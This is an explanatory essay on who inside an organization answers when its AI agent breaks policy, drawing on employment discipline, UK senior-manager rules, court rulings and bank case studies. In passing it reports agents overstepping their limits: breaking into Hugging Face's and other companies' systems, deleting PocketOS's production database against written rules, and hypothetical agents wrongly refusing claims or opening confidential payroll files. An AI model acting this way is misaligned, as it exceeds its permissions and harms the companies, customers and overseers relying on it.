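# Who answers inside an organization when its AI agent breaks policy

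## What discipline does for staff, and what is missing when an agent does the job

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in a company's systems, such as paying, deleting or sending, without a person choosing each step. Companies now use agents for work that employees used to do, and most of that work is covered by internal rules, such as spending limits, approval steps and restrictions on who may see which data. A policy breach is an action that breaks the organization's own rules, whether or not it also breaks the law. Companies have long experience of dealing with breaches by employees, but their settled methods depend on a person having broken the rule, and it is not obvious who inside the company should answer when an agent did. In a 2025 survey of 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and the UK by Asana, a maker of work-management software, a third did not know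 whom to contact about an AI-related issue, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability*.

### An invoice above the limit

Suppose a clerk who pays a company's suppliers can pay invoices of up to £10,000 alone but needs the finance manager's approval for anything larger. While the manager is away and a supplier is pressing for its money, the clerk pays that supplier's £14,200 invoice without approval. The warehouse had rejected the goods two days earlier. The company may never get the money back, and the loss comes out of the warehouse's budget.

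When a month-end check finds a payment with no second approval, the finance manager asks the clerk for an explanation, decides how serious the lapse was and picks a sanction. The *Code of Practice on discipline and grievance procedures* (2015), from Acas, Britain's public body for workplace disputes, sets out an official version of this routine. The employer should establish the facts, give the employee the complaint in writing, and hold a hearing where the employee can answer it, present evidence and call witnesses. Where practicable, one person should investigate and another should run the hearing. Misconduct usually brings a written warning that sets out the change required and the consequences of a repeat. A further offence brings a final warning, after which the employee may be dismissed. Fraud or gross negligence can justify dismissal for a first offence. The employee can appeal, and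 an employment tribunal can raise an award by up to 25 per cent if the employer unreasonably ignored the code.

This clerk has a clean record, so a written warning and an hour of training on the approval rules will probably be enough. The finance manager then reminds the rest of the team about the limit, and they understand why because they know what happened.

If an agent pays the same invoice, the month-end check works as before. The investigation may even go better, because software can record each step it takes. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions.

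An agent will explain its actions on request, but it generates that explanation after the event, and the log is better evidence of what led to the payment. Often the reason lies outside the agent. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes breaches in which the model never receives the deciding facts, such as who a recipient is, where a document came from or which policy applies. If whoever set up the agent didn't give it access to the warehouse's record of rejected goods, or to the approval limits, that omission explains why it paid.

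Judgement shifts in the same direction. The finance manager can still find that the payment broke the rule. But a hearing is held largely to establish whether the clerk was careless, dishonest or never told about the limit. When an agent made the payment, these become questions about its instructions, permissions and testing.

The disciplinary routine breaks down at the sanction, because an agent has no pay or next job to lose. The company can cut its permissions or switch it off. SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs*, an article in the security trade press, sets out "probation", with a narrower scope and closer monitoring, followed by "revocation", but a human remains accountable throughout. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains why such measures only resemble discipline. A sanction matters because it changes the future of the person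 who acted, whereas an update changes an artefact or how a company deploys it. They are "both feedback, but only one is accountability in the institutional sense".

### Accountability, cause and liability

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defines accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European institutions in mind, but the definition fits the invoice well enough, with the clerk as the actor and the finance manager as the forum. He includes possible consequences because without them an explanation is only information. The forum doesn't have to impose any. A clerk who explains the payment and leaves without a warning has still answered for it, because the manager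 could have given one.

On this definition, a complete log of an agent's actions is not accountability, because transparency alone does not make anyone answer to a forum. Permission settings are a form of control, which for Bovens is a wider category than accountability and includes orders, incentives and rules as well as account-giving. A company can therefore control an agent tightly and still have no one who answers for it.

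Causing an outcome is different from having to answer for it. The agent caused the payment, much as a power cut can cause a missed one, but neither can be asked to justify what happened. A finance manager may have to answer for a payment they did not cause, such as one that went out during a holiday. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, lists establishing facts and assigning causality as one part of accountability, alongside applying standards to conduct and being able to sanction it.

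Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a punishment. It usually falls on the company, and it does not determine who inside it answers for the violation.

### The jobs that discipline does

A single warning to the clerk deters, corrects, sends a signal to colleagues and gives the warehouse some satisfaction. Dismissal would also remove the clerk. Nobody needs to distinguish these purposes, because one measure serves them together. With an agent, one measure no longer does so, and some of the purposes can still be served much better than others.

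Discipline deters staff before any breach. The clerk hesitates over the £14,200 payment because a warning might follow. DeBardeleben calls the absence of this pressure in an agent "accountability asymmetry", since the agent's errors have consequences only for the people and institutions around it. Better foresight would not replace that pressure, because an agent could predict that the month-end check will flag the payment and still make it if its instructions reward clearing the queue. The company's own liability affects the agent's actions only through limits the company built in beforehand. DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure on human staff is often weak and not always fair, so the loss is a matter of degree. It is greater when the agent can change more and when its changes are harder to undo.

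An agent is easier to remove than an employee because revoking its credentials requires no hearing or notice period. But if the company then restarts the same model with the same instructions and access, it has, for practical purposes, reinstated the agent it removed, whereas it would replace a dismissed clerk with someone else.

An agent's mistakes can also be corrected, sometimes more effectively than a person's. The company can make the payment system block any invoice above £10,000 that lacks a second approval, which works better than an hour of training. But somebody has to notice the fault, have the authority to change the system, and make the change.

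Discipline sends a signal to other staff when they can see what happens to the person disciplined. US enforcement agencies' guide to the American law on foreign bribery, quoted in Compliance Week's *Using incentives in a compliance program*, reports that many companies have found that publicizing disciplinary actions internally has an important deterrent effect. But a mild sanction may not be enough. *The Social Implications of Punishing Unethical Behavior* reports an experiment in which observers saw unethical conduct at work go unpunished, receive an appropriate punishment, or receive a harsh one. Only the harsh punishment changed what observers expected to follow from such conduct. If an appropriate punishment of a person didn't change those expectations, a notice that the IT department has narrowed an agent's permissions seems unlikely to make the next clerk more careful.

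Observers in the same experiment generally judged justice most favourably when the punishment was harshest. The warehouse manager, who has lost £14,200 through no fault of the warehouse, will want more than a changed setting, and may blame the agent even though only a person can bear consequences. The finding is also a reason for caution, because if onlookers approve of severity, a company under pressure can satisfy them by punishing whichever employee was nearest to the incident, even if that person had little to do with the payment.

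### The responsibility gap, and who chose to deploy

Whether any person deserves to answer is an older dispute. The computer scientist Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some machines nobody does. He adopts the view that a person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with an operating manual that specifies what it will do, and an operator who runs the machine on those terms takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.

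A machine that learns while it works has no such manual. Matthias imagined an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that she misses a meeting and her company loses money. The lift had changed its own parameters to suit the traffic in the building. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent what it did that day, and the operator could not predict it either. Matthias concluded that holding anyone responsible would be unjust because nobody had enough control. He argued that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or live with a "responsibility gap".

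The argument does not fit today's agents exactly, because many of them do not rewrite themselves on the job. A call to a language model is often stateless, as DeBardeleben notes, and any memory is stored in the software around it. But the part of the argument that matters for the invoice still applies, since a vendor cannot list for the finance department everything a payments agent will do.

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, gave the main reply. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) argued that people design, fund, release and accept the machines that nobody can control. She separated two decisions that Matthias had treated as one, the decision to operate a system that nobody can fully predict and the decision to accept that nobody answers for it. Nothing in the technology forces the second decision. Other writers she surveys go further and deny that responsibility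 requires control. Strict liability makes companies pay for outcomes they could not have prevented, and professional duty can bind engineers in a similar way.

Johnson is right that somebody always chose to deploy the system, so a company always has someone to ask when an agent breaks policy. But that only partly settles who answers for the invoice. Whoever approved the payments agent can fairly answer for letting software pay suppliers and for the limits that came with that choice, but did not choose to pay £14,200 for rejected goods. One team may also select the agent, another connect it to the bank and a third give it daily instructions, so "whoever deployed it" can refer to many people. This difficulty is known as the problem of many hands.

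### A ruling against the company

Courts can avoid that difficulty by holding the company as a whole responsible. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, a traveller could claim the reduced fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction and did not get it.

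In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Rivers (2024) took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

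The chatbot only gave information, so it was not an agent in the full sense, but the ruling shows the reach and limits of liability. Rivers did not need to ask who at Air Canada had approved the chatbot's answers, who could have corrected them, or whether anyone there was questioned about them afterwards. The only trace of an internal response in the decision is from February 2023, when an airline representative admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada thus planned to correct the chatbot, but the ruling does not record whether anyone also had to explain the error to a superior.

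A contract with the agent's vendor does not settle who answers inside the deploying company, because it can only divide losses and duties between the two companies. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, describes the deploying company as the one that sets the policy, allocates the roles and places the system in its workflow. Only that company can decide which of its own people answers for those choices.

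Internal rules often fail to settle who is responsible, too. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) examined the policies of six open-source software projects, which accept code from outside volunteers. Four made "the contributor" responsible and did not provide for a submission with no human contributor behind it. When an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a plotting library, the maintainers could reject it under an existing prohibition. SymPy, an algebra library, had no such rule, and by May 2026 a proposal to write one had closed without adoption. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), governance practitioners at companies wanted every problem to have a clear owner but doubted that people could oversee every agent and each of its decisions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of autonomous agents, found that people tend to treat an agent's owner as responsible, but left open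 whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the action or the deploying organization.

### Four views

Bovens described several ways a forum can proceed when many people contributed to a failure. It can call on the head of the organization to answer, judge each individual by their own contribution, or hold the organization itself to account. Three of the four views on agents match these approaches. The remaining view has no precedent in his scheme, where every actor is a person or an organization.

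- A named senior executive should answer for what agents do in their area, whether or not that executive had any part in the particular action.
- The agent's supervisor or user should answer, because that person gave it the task and is closest to what it does.
- The organization as a whole should treat the breach as its own failure and repair the arrangements that allowed it, without looking for one person to blame.
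- The agent itself should face something like discipline, with a record of its conduct and the loss of permissions when it breaks the rules.

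## The case for making a named senior executive answer

The main reason to make a named executive answer is that an executive who controls the budget, the staffing and the launch date can order the changes that prevent a breach. Two changes would have stopped the £14,200 payment: a connection to the warehouse's records, and a block on large invoices without a second approval. The connection costs money, the block slows payments, and doing either properly may mean postponing the agent's launch. A member of staff who works with the agent every day can ask for these changes but cannot order them.

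Supporters of this view also want the executive named before anything goes wrong. After a breach, every team involved may have a reasonable explanation, and the company can still end up with nobody who answers for it. If the company named an executive at launch, the teams give their explanations to that executive, who still has to answer for the breach. The executive also has a reason to ask awkward questions while the design can still change. It is also fairer to choose the person in advance than during a scandal.

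Matthias's objection, that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to deserve blame for what it does, is weaker against this view. The executive has to show that they used the powers they had, not that they controlled the payment itself.

Britain applied this reasoning to its banks after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, concluded that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which makes named executives personally accountable for defined areas of a firm. It has covered banks since 2016 and reached most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Companies outside finance are not subject to it, but they can copy its method.

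### From approval to penalty

Two regulators run the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers.

The regulators list certain jobs, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and chief operations officer, as senior management functions. A firm needs a regulator's approval for each person who holds one, though a stand-in can cover a sudden vacancy for a limited time.

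Each senior manager then has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business they run. The regulators also prescribe certain responsibilities that a firm must give to somebody. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), the most important consideration in choosing the holder is whether they are the most senior person managing that area. Banks and larger firms of other kinds also draw up a responsibilities map, which combines the statements and shows who reports to whom. If nobody's statement covers claims handling, the map should show the gap.

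These documents matter because of the duty of responsibility, a provision of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A regulator can act against a senior manager under it by proving that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the manager was responsible, at the time, for the activities in which the breach occurred;
- the manager did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of a person in that position to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

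The statement of responsibilities usually settles the second point. The third is the reasonable-steps test. The regulators can fine or publicly censure a manager who fails it, or suspend or restrict their approval. They can separately ban people from working in finance if they consider them unfit.

The regulator bears the burden of proof. Parliament had first legislated to make managers prove that they took reasonable steps, but it dropped that requirement in 2016. This makes a considerable difference for AI agents, because the regulator now has to show what a competent manager would have done about a technology with few settled practices. FCA guidance compares the manager with a competent one in the same post at the same time, so hindsight should not count against anyone.

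A regulator can also use the conduct rules, which bind senior managers personally, without proving that the firm broke a requirement. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the main rules require a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulatory standards. Another rule requires senior managers to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee the delegation effectively. Because an agent is not a person, the natural reading is that the executive delegates to whoever runs the agent and must oversee that employee.

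The nearest precedent is the PRA's 2023 fine of £81,620 against Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, a British bank. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the risks of relying on its main IT supplier, and in particular that the bank obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. His failure was in the evidence he accepted, though he neither wrote nor operated the faulty software. An executive who buys an agent from a supplier is in a similar position.

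### An insurer's claims agent

Suppose an insurer lets an agent settle household claims. Company policy requires a person to decide any claim above £5,000 and any claim from a customer the insurer has marked as vulnerable. In March the supplier of the underlying model releases a new version. Over the next five weeks the agent refuses 140 claims from vulnerable customers without referring any of them to a person.

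The duty of responsibility applies only if the insurer 
broke a regulatory requirement as well as its own policy. Here the regulator could probably point to the Consumer Duty, the FCA's rule that firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Paying the £14,200 invoice without approval probably wouldn't break a regulatory requirement, even at a bank, so the executive would have to explain it to the board but would be unlikely to hear from the FCA. The regime therefore covers only some of the policy breaches that a company cares about, and a company that wants an executive to answer for the rest has to put that in its own rules.

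The senior manager for claims might say that the breach was outside their area, because the chief operations officer runs the technology and the chief risk officer sets the risk controls. Addleshaw Goddard think it unlikely that a senior manager could exclude their own responsibility in this way.

Regulators decided most of their enforcement cases before AI tools were common, so Addleshaw Goddard infers what counts as reasonable steps from past decisions about IT systems. It concludes that senior managers must consider what a tool is for, understand what it depends on, examine how the firm prepared and tested it, take care over its approval and evaluate how it performs. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026), another law firm's briefing, adds that, for AI in particular, regulators are likely to expect monitoring while the system is live and records good enough to reconstruct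 how it reached a decision. For the claims agent, the evidence might look like this.

| Matter | Would help to clear the executive | Would help to sink the executive |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A written decision on the agent's use and limits, with test results for vulnerable customers' claims | Approval on the strength of the supplier's demonstration |
| The referral rule | A block in the claims system that keeps reserved claims away from the agent | A sentence in the agent's instructions, with no check behind it |
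| The new version | A contract that requires notice of changes, and a fresh test before live use | Nobody at the insurer knew that the model had changed |
| Monitoring | Weekly referral figures, with a threshold that triggers a review | Monthly figures for speed and cost only |
| Delegation | A competent deputy with authority to stop the agent, whom the executive questions regularly | A deputy with the title but without the time, skill or authority |
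| Response | The executive stopped the agent within a day of the first warning and had staff reopen the refused claims | Complaints reached the executive in week two, and the agent ran until week five |

The referral figures would probably weigh most heavily. A drop to zero is easy to see without understanding how the model works, and a competent head of claims would have asked for the figures.

Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder case. A senior manager is advised that a tool may sometimes behave unexpectedly because of limitations that nobody can yet remove, and approves it after a successful pilot. The tool cuts the average decision time from a month to two days. For 95% of customers the outcome is the same as before, but for the other 5% the tool fails badly and causes serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable for approving the tool, but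 considers the point arguable under the present rules.

The approval is the easier part to defend. But the duty also covers breaches that continue, and an insurer with 200,000 claims a year would have failed more than 800 customers before its first monthly report. An executive who was warned in writing about unexpected behaviour and still settled for monthly figures would struggle to call that reasonable.

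### How much is reasonable?

Critics of the regime mostly accept that senior managers should answer for something, but they complain that nobody can say how much those managers have to do. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported in January that lawyers wanted the FCA to close gaps that could leave executives exposed when AI systems fail. Parliament's Treasury Committee seems to have heard evidence that this uncertainty and the fear of personal liability were holding back some uses of AI.

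This is difficult partly because the models change. A bank could validate a traditional credit model before launch and then review it periodically. A general-purpose model may update continuously, draw on other companies' data and give different answers to similar questions, so a test in February may reveal little about its behaviour in April. Live monitoring is the obvious remedy, but the reasonable-steps test does not specify how often to retest an agent or what error rate an executive may tolerate.

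Suppliers add to the problem. Addleshaw Goddard note that detailed due diligence may not be realistic when a model is proprietary, and that an executive may have to answer for the effects of a change the supplier made without explaining it. The Treasury Committee also heard that senior managers struggled to assess the risks of some AI tools, particularly of harm to consumers, because the tools were opaque.

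Personal culpability is also hard to apply to an agent's breach. Under FCA guidance on the conduct rules, it depends on whether the person's conduct was deliberate and whether it fell below a reasonable standard. An executive deploys an agent deliberately, but does not intend the agent's breach and often does not know about it. The regulator therefore has to judge the decision to deploy by the risk the executive accepted, and there is little agreement about which risks are acceptable.

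According to *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, the FCA's position is that AI does not dilute senior management's accountability, even where a firm outsources the system. The FCA also treats the quality of the data behind a model as a question of conduct, which executives cannot leave to technical staff. Some object that it is unduly burdensome to answer for systems one does not fully understand. The FCA's response, according to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), is that it is reasonable to expect a senior manager to have some understanding of them.

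The regulators have the stronger argument about suppliers. An executive who cannot inspect a model can still restrict what it can do, test it on the firm's own cases, insist on notice of changes, or decline to buy it. The fine on Abarca shows that an executive can be made to answer for the decision to rely on a supplier. The regulators' reply about the missing standard is weaker. They have a sound reason not to publish a fixed list of steps, since it would soon be out of date and some managers would complete it without thinking about their own agents. But the statement that accountability remains with senior management does not help an executive decide whether to retest weekly or quarterly.

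### The UK position at the end of 2026

The demand for guidance grew out of evidence the Treasury Committee heard in late 2025. David Geale, the FCA's executive director for payments and digital finance, told the Committee that individuals in financial firms were "on the hook" for harm that AI caused to consumers. BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services* records that, at the same hearings, the FCA confirmed it would keep relying on existing frameworks that apply to any technology.

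In its report of 20 January 2026, the Committee concluded that the FCA and the PRA were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. It asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. The guidance was to cover how existing consumer protection rules apply to AI, and accountability under the SM&CR, including the level of assurance that senior managers should have about systems that could harm customers.

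Reforms to the SM&CR followed in April, but they were about efficiency and did not address AI. Firms now have up to six months to notify the regulators of changes to statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps, and the FCA has issued guidance on when a firm may split a prescribed responsibility between people. Firms must still keep a full record of the statements, which matters for agents because software can move between departments more easily than a team of clerks. If the insurer does not update its records when responsibility for the claims agent moves, nobody will be able to establish later who was responsible for it in March. When a senior manager's post falls vacant, a firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. A stand-in can continue until the regulator decides and is subject to the senior managers' conduct rules, so a handover should not leave an agent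 without anyone who answers for it. The FCA expected to consult later in the year on a second phase, which could alter the senior management functions if the Treasury changes the legislation.

The FCA had meanwhile asked Sheldon Mills to review the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services. In March, *UK finance firms face AI standards gap but need governance plans* (Hersey and Gerace, 2026) reported his warning that humans would still need to be accountable for firms' use of AI. His final report, published on 6 July, left the senior managers' regime in place. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, no participating firm had argued for changing the accountability model, although many were working out how to keep complying with it.

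Mills also argued for keeping the regime because, if firms are racing to adopt AI, personal accountability could stop them from pursuing growth regardless of the consequences and treating regulatory penalties as acceptable. The argument is plausible, because a company can set money aside for a fine but an executive can do little to prepare for a ban. But it assumes that executives think enforcement is likely, and whether the regime has changed their behaviour is a separate, empirical question.

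Mills also conceded that, without guidance, opaque decisions and gradual changes in a model's behaviour could make it harder for a regulator to identify who was actually responsible, and harder for senior managers to show that they had meaningful control. This weakens one of the main arguments for naming an executive, that nobody has to search for the responsible person afterwards. A statement of responsibilities still records whose area it was, but it does not show whether that person could have done anything. Mills recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show that they took reasonable steps as AI becomes more autonomous.

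The FCA had ruled out new regulations for AI, a position an official repeated in a blog post quoted by the trade publication FOW (2026). The regulator had instead promised examples of good and poor practice. It published these on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), which draws on its supervision, its talks with firms and its AI testing schemes. *Law & AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins reprinted by LawFuel, identifies three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The note advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to be ready to show evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations.

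According to a media alert reproduced by Wraight (2026) in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, the regulator found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, with governance lagging behind deployment. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, highlighted the risk of depending too heavily on suppliers. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* said more than 200 firms had failings and expected enforcement to follow. Unclear accountability is an awkward finding because the SM&CR had by then required these firms, for between seven and ten years, to write down who was responsible for what. Evidently, firms had not worked out where AI belonged in those documents.

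On 24 November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that, under this approach, a regulated firm remains responsible whether it builds an agent or buys one, and accountability stays with the business and its senior management. Much of the page concerns agents that act for consumers, including how customers authorize transactions and whether they understand how much authority they have given the agent. The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology companies and policymakers.

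So far the FCA has met the Committee's request only in part. It published before the deadline and covered both subjects, but the Committee had also asked what level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers, and lawyers remain dissatisfied with the answer. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the October findings give little indication of what the regulator expects. Business Quarter's account of the November page contains no such standard either. Examples of good practice will help an executive avoid obvious mistakes, but the head of claims in the 95% case will not be able to judge from them whether approving the tool was reasonable.

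### Why no executive holds the AI job

A senior management function for AI, with one approved person in each firm, could make accountability clearer. The regulators considered something close to this. Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI* lists the options they consulted on: a prescribed responsibility for AI, an addition to existing managers' statements of responsibilities, or guidance on how reasonable steps extend to AI. According to *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a guide from the recruitment firm FD Capital, firms replied that their existing governance and the SM&CR were sufficient, and the regulators agreed. Both regulators maintained that position before the Treasury Committee.

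Firms had an obvious interest in avoiding another personally accountable post, but there is also a good argument against creating one. An insurer may use AI in claims, complaints, pricing and fraud detection. A head of AI would have to answer for decisions in departments whose budgets and staff somebody else controls, and so would lack the power that justifies making an executive answer. The heads of those departments could also treat every agent failure as the head of AI's problem, whereas under the present arrangement, as FD Capital put it, nobody can say that AI is another person's job.

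The disadvantage is that several people may now share responsibility for one agent. Addleshaw Goddard expect attention to fall on the chief operations officer in many firms, because that post usually covers technology, while the chief risk officer is in charge of overall risk controls and each business head answers for outcomes in their own area. The problem of many hands then reappears among the executives. A firm can reduce it by naming one owner for each agent, who must answer for what that agent does, and by recording the name in its responsibilities map. Kennedys' *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK* advises firms to be able to show evidence of who owns each system. The head of claims should own the claims agent, because they decide how it deals with customers. The chief operations officer would answer for whether the off switch works, and the chief risk officer for whether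 the firm's limits were sensible.

### Australia and Singapore

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. It resembles the British model. Firms register accountable persons, larger ones file statements and a map, and each accountable person must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law in their area. But the Australian statute partly defines those steps, which include appropriate governance and risk controls, safeguards against inappropriate delegation, procedures for finding and fixing problems, and action when someone does not comply. None of these steps is specific to AI, but the head of claims could fit most of the items in the table above under them.

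The sanctions differ more. The Australian regulator can disqualify an executive who fails in the duty, but does not normally fine them. Above a minimum amount, the employer must hold back at least 40% of the executive's variable pay for at least four years, and reduce it if they breach their obligations. A company in another industry could copy the pay deferral through its employment contracts, but it could not ban anyone from a profession.

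Singapore relies on guidelines. Since September 2021 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, has expected firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions and state what each one answers for. Departing from the guidelines is not an offence in itself, but it can affect how the Authority assesses a firm's risk. In November 2025 the Authority proposed further guidelines on AI, including AI agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess how much each one matters. These guidelines would give executives more practical direction about AI than Britain's reasonable-steps test does, although the personal consequences of ignoring them would be milder.

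## The case for making the agent's supervisor or user answer

Many people think that when an agent breaks a rule, the person who gave it the instruction or who checks its work every day should answer. That person usually knows far more about the task than a senior manager does. A head of claims, for example, may have to answer for a dozen agents without ever having instructed one. People who hold this view regard an agent as a tool and look to the person using it, as a company would look to the driver if it found a dent in its van.

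Trent (2026) makes this argument at length in *Don't Blame the Bot*, a post on his technology blog. He accepts that people now give an agent a goal and let it work out the method, whereas programmers used to specify both. But people still choose which tools the agent can use, which data it can see, whose account it acts under and whether someone must approve an irreversible step. When an agent does something its employer did not want, Trent looks for the mistake in those choices. A careful instruction would tell the agent to delete records more than 90 days old from a test dataset, never to touch live data or backups, and to stop and ask if the number of records exceeds a set limit, rather than just to "clean up the environment".

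Supervisors and users are closer to the facts than executives are, which is the main advantage of making them answer instead. A clerk who tells a payments agent to clear the overdue invoices knows which supplier has been phoning and why the queue is long. An executive would learn this weeks later from a report, if at all. The clerk can also correct a badly worded instruction the same afternoon.

The argument faces the problem of many hands, because the "we" who choose the goal, the tools and the permissions in Trent's account are usually different employees. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a customer-complaints agent to draft a reply. The company has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application's developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent then sends out private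 information, the disclosure results from the company's and the developer's decisions as well as the employee's request.

### Andrew Ferguson on blaming the tool

In 2026, the tool argument gained the support of Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. That summer, agents being tested at AI companies had broken into other companies' systems. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he saw such language as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused. He argued that people do not wonder what should happen to a tool that has merely followed an instruction. Brinsa quotes him promising to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these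 tools" for as long as he is chairman.

Ferguson was talking about the liability of companies, so his remarks do not settle which employee should answer inside one. Brinsa also points out that they are not law. But Ferguson had earlier supported a limit on liability. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate fake consumer reviews. In Brinsa's summary, he held that the provider of a product with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. An employer that applied the same standard to its staff would have to ask what the person who instructed the agent knew, not just whether they had instructed it.

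Agents have sometimes broken explicit written rules, as one did when it deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. Ferguson therefore oversimplified when he said that, after AI companies claimed a system was out of human control, audit trails showed it doing what it had been told. But he is right that the trails are valuable. Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need logs of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. An employer could use the same logs to tell a clerk's bad instruction from an engineer's overly broad grant of access.

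Logs are less useful for showing intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, agrees that agents do not act independently of their creators, but he told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are a poor fit for what agents do. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies only to people who gain access intentionally. Employers will face a similar problem if an employee asks an agent to finish a staffing report and it opens confidential payroll files to do so, because the employee did not intend to see those files. An accusation of deliberate misconduct would probably fail, and the employer would have to show that the employee was careless.

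### Policies, owners and "digital employees"

Employers apply this view by writing acceptable-use policies for AI and naming an owner or supervisor for each agent. In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), Vanessa Lapointe, a partner at the Canadian law firm Borden Ladner Gervais, says a good policy covers which tools staff may use, what information they may enter, what review a person must do before anyone acts on the output, and what to do when something goes wrong.

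Such a policy suits a chatbot better than an agent, because nobody can review an agent's output before acting on it if the agent has already acted. The company then has to make the agent pause for review, or appoint someone to watch it and intervene.

BNY, a large American bank, does some of both. Each of its "digital employees" is a bundle of agents with its own login, an employee number and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. Business Chief's *BNY CEO* quotes the chief executive, Robin Vince, as saying that each will "report to a human manager". Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported on the scheme in October 2025. The bank had nearly 140 by the time of Microsoft's case study *The making of a frontier firm*, which PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) dates to May 2026.

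One agent repairs cross-border payments. If the address on a payment is incomplete, it works out, for example, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. Supervisors have a live dashboard showing volumes, processing times, missed transactions and approvals.

The arrangement has real strengths, although Microsoft sells cloud services and AI tools to BNY and so has an interest in a flattering account. Rachel Lewis, who oversees several digital employees in the bank's operations, led the team that built the payments digital employee with BNY's engineers, and they deliberately kept its task narrow. A supervisor who helped set the limits can fairly answer for them. The separate logins also let the bank trace an action to one digital employee and so to one supervisor.

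It is less clear how closely anyone can supervise the agents, since Lewis is also responsible for thousands of human staff. According to Microsoft, a payment check that used to take five or six minutes now takes less than 30 seconds. If that includes the human review, the reviewer has little time to notice that the agent has chosen the wrong York. Neither Microsoft nor Axios describes what happens to a supervisor whose digital employee breaks a rule. The bank has assigned people to review the work but may not have decided who answers when a review fails.

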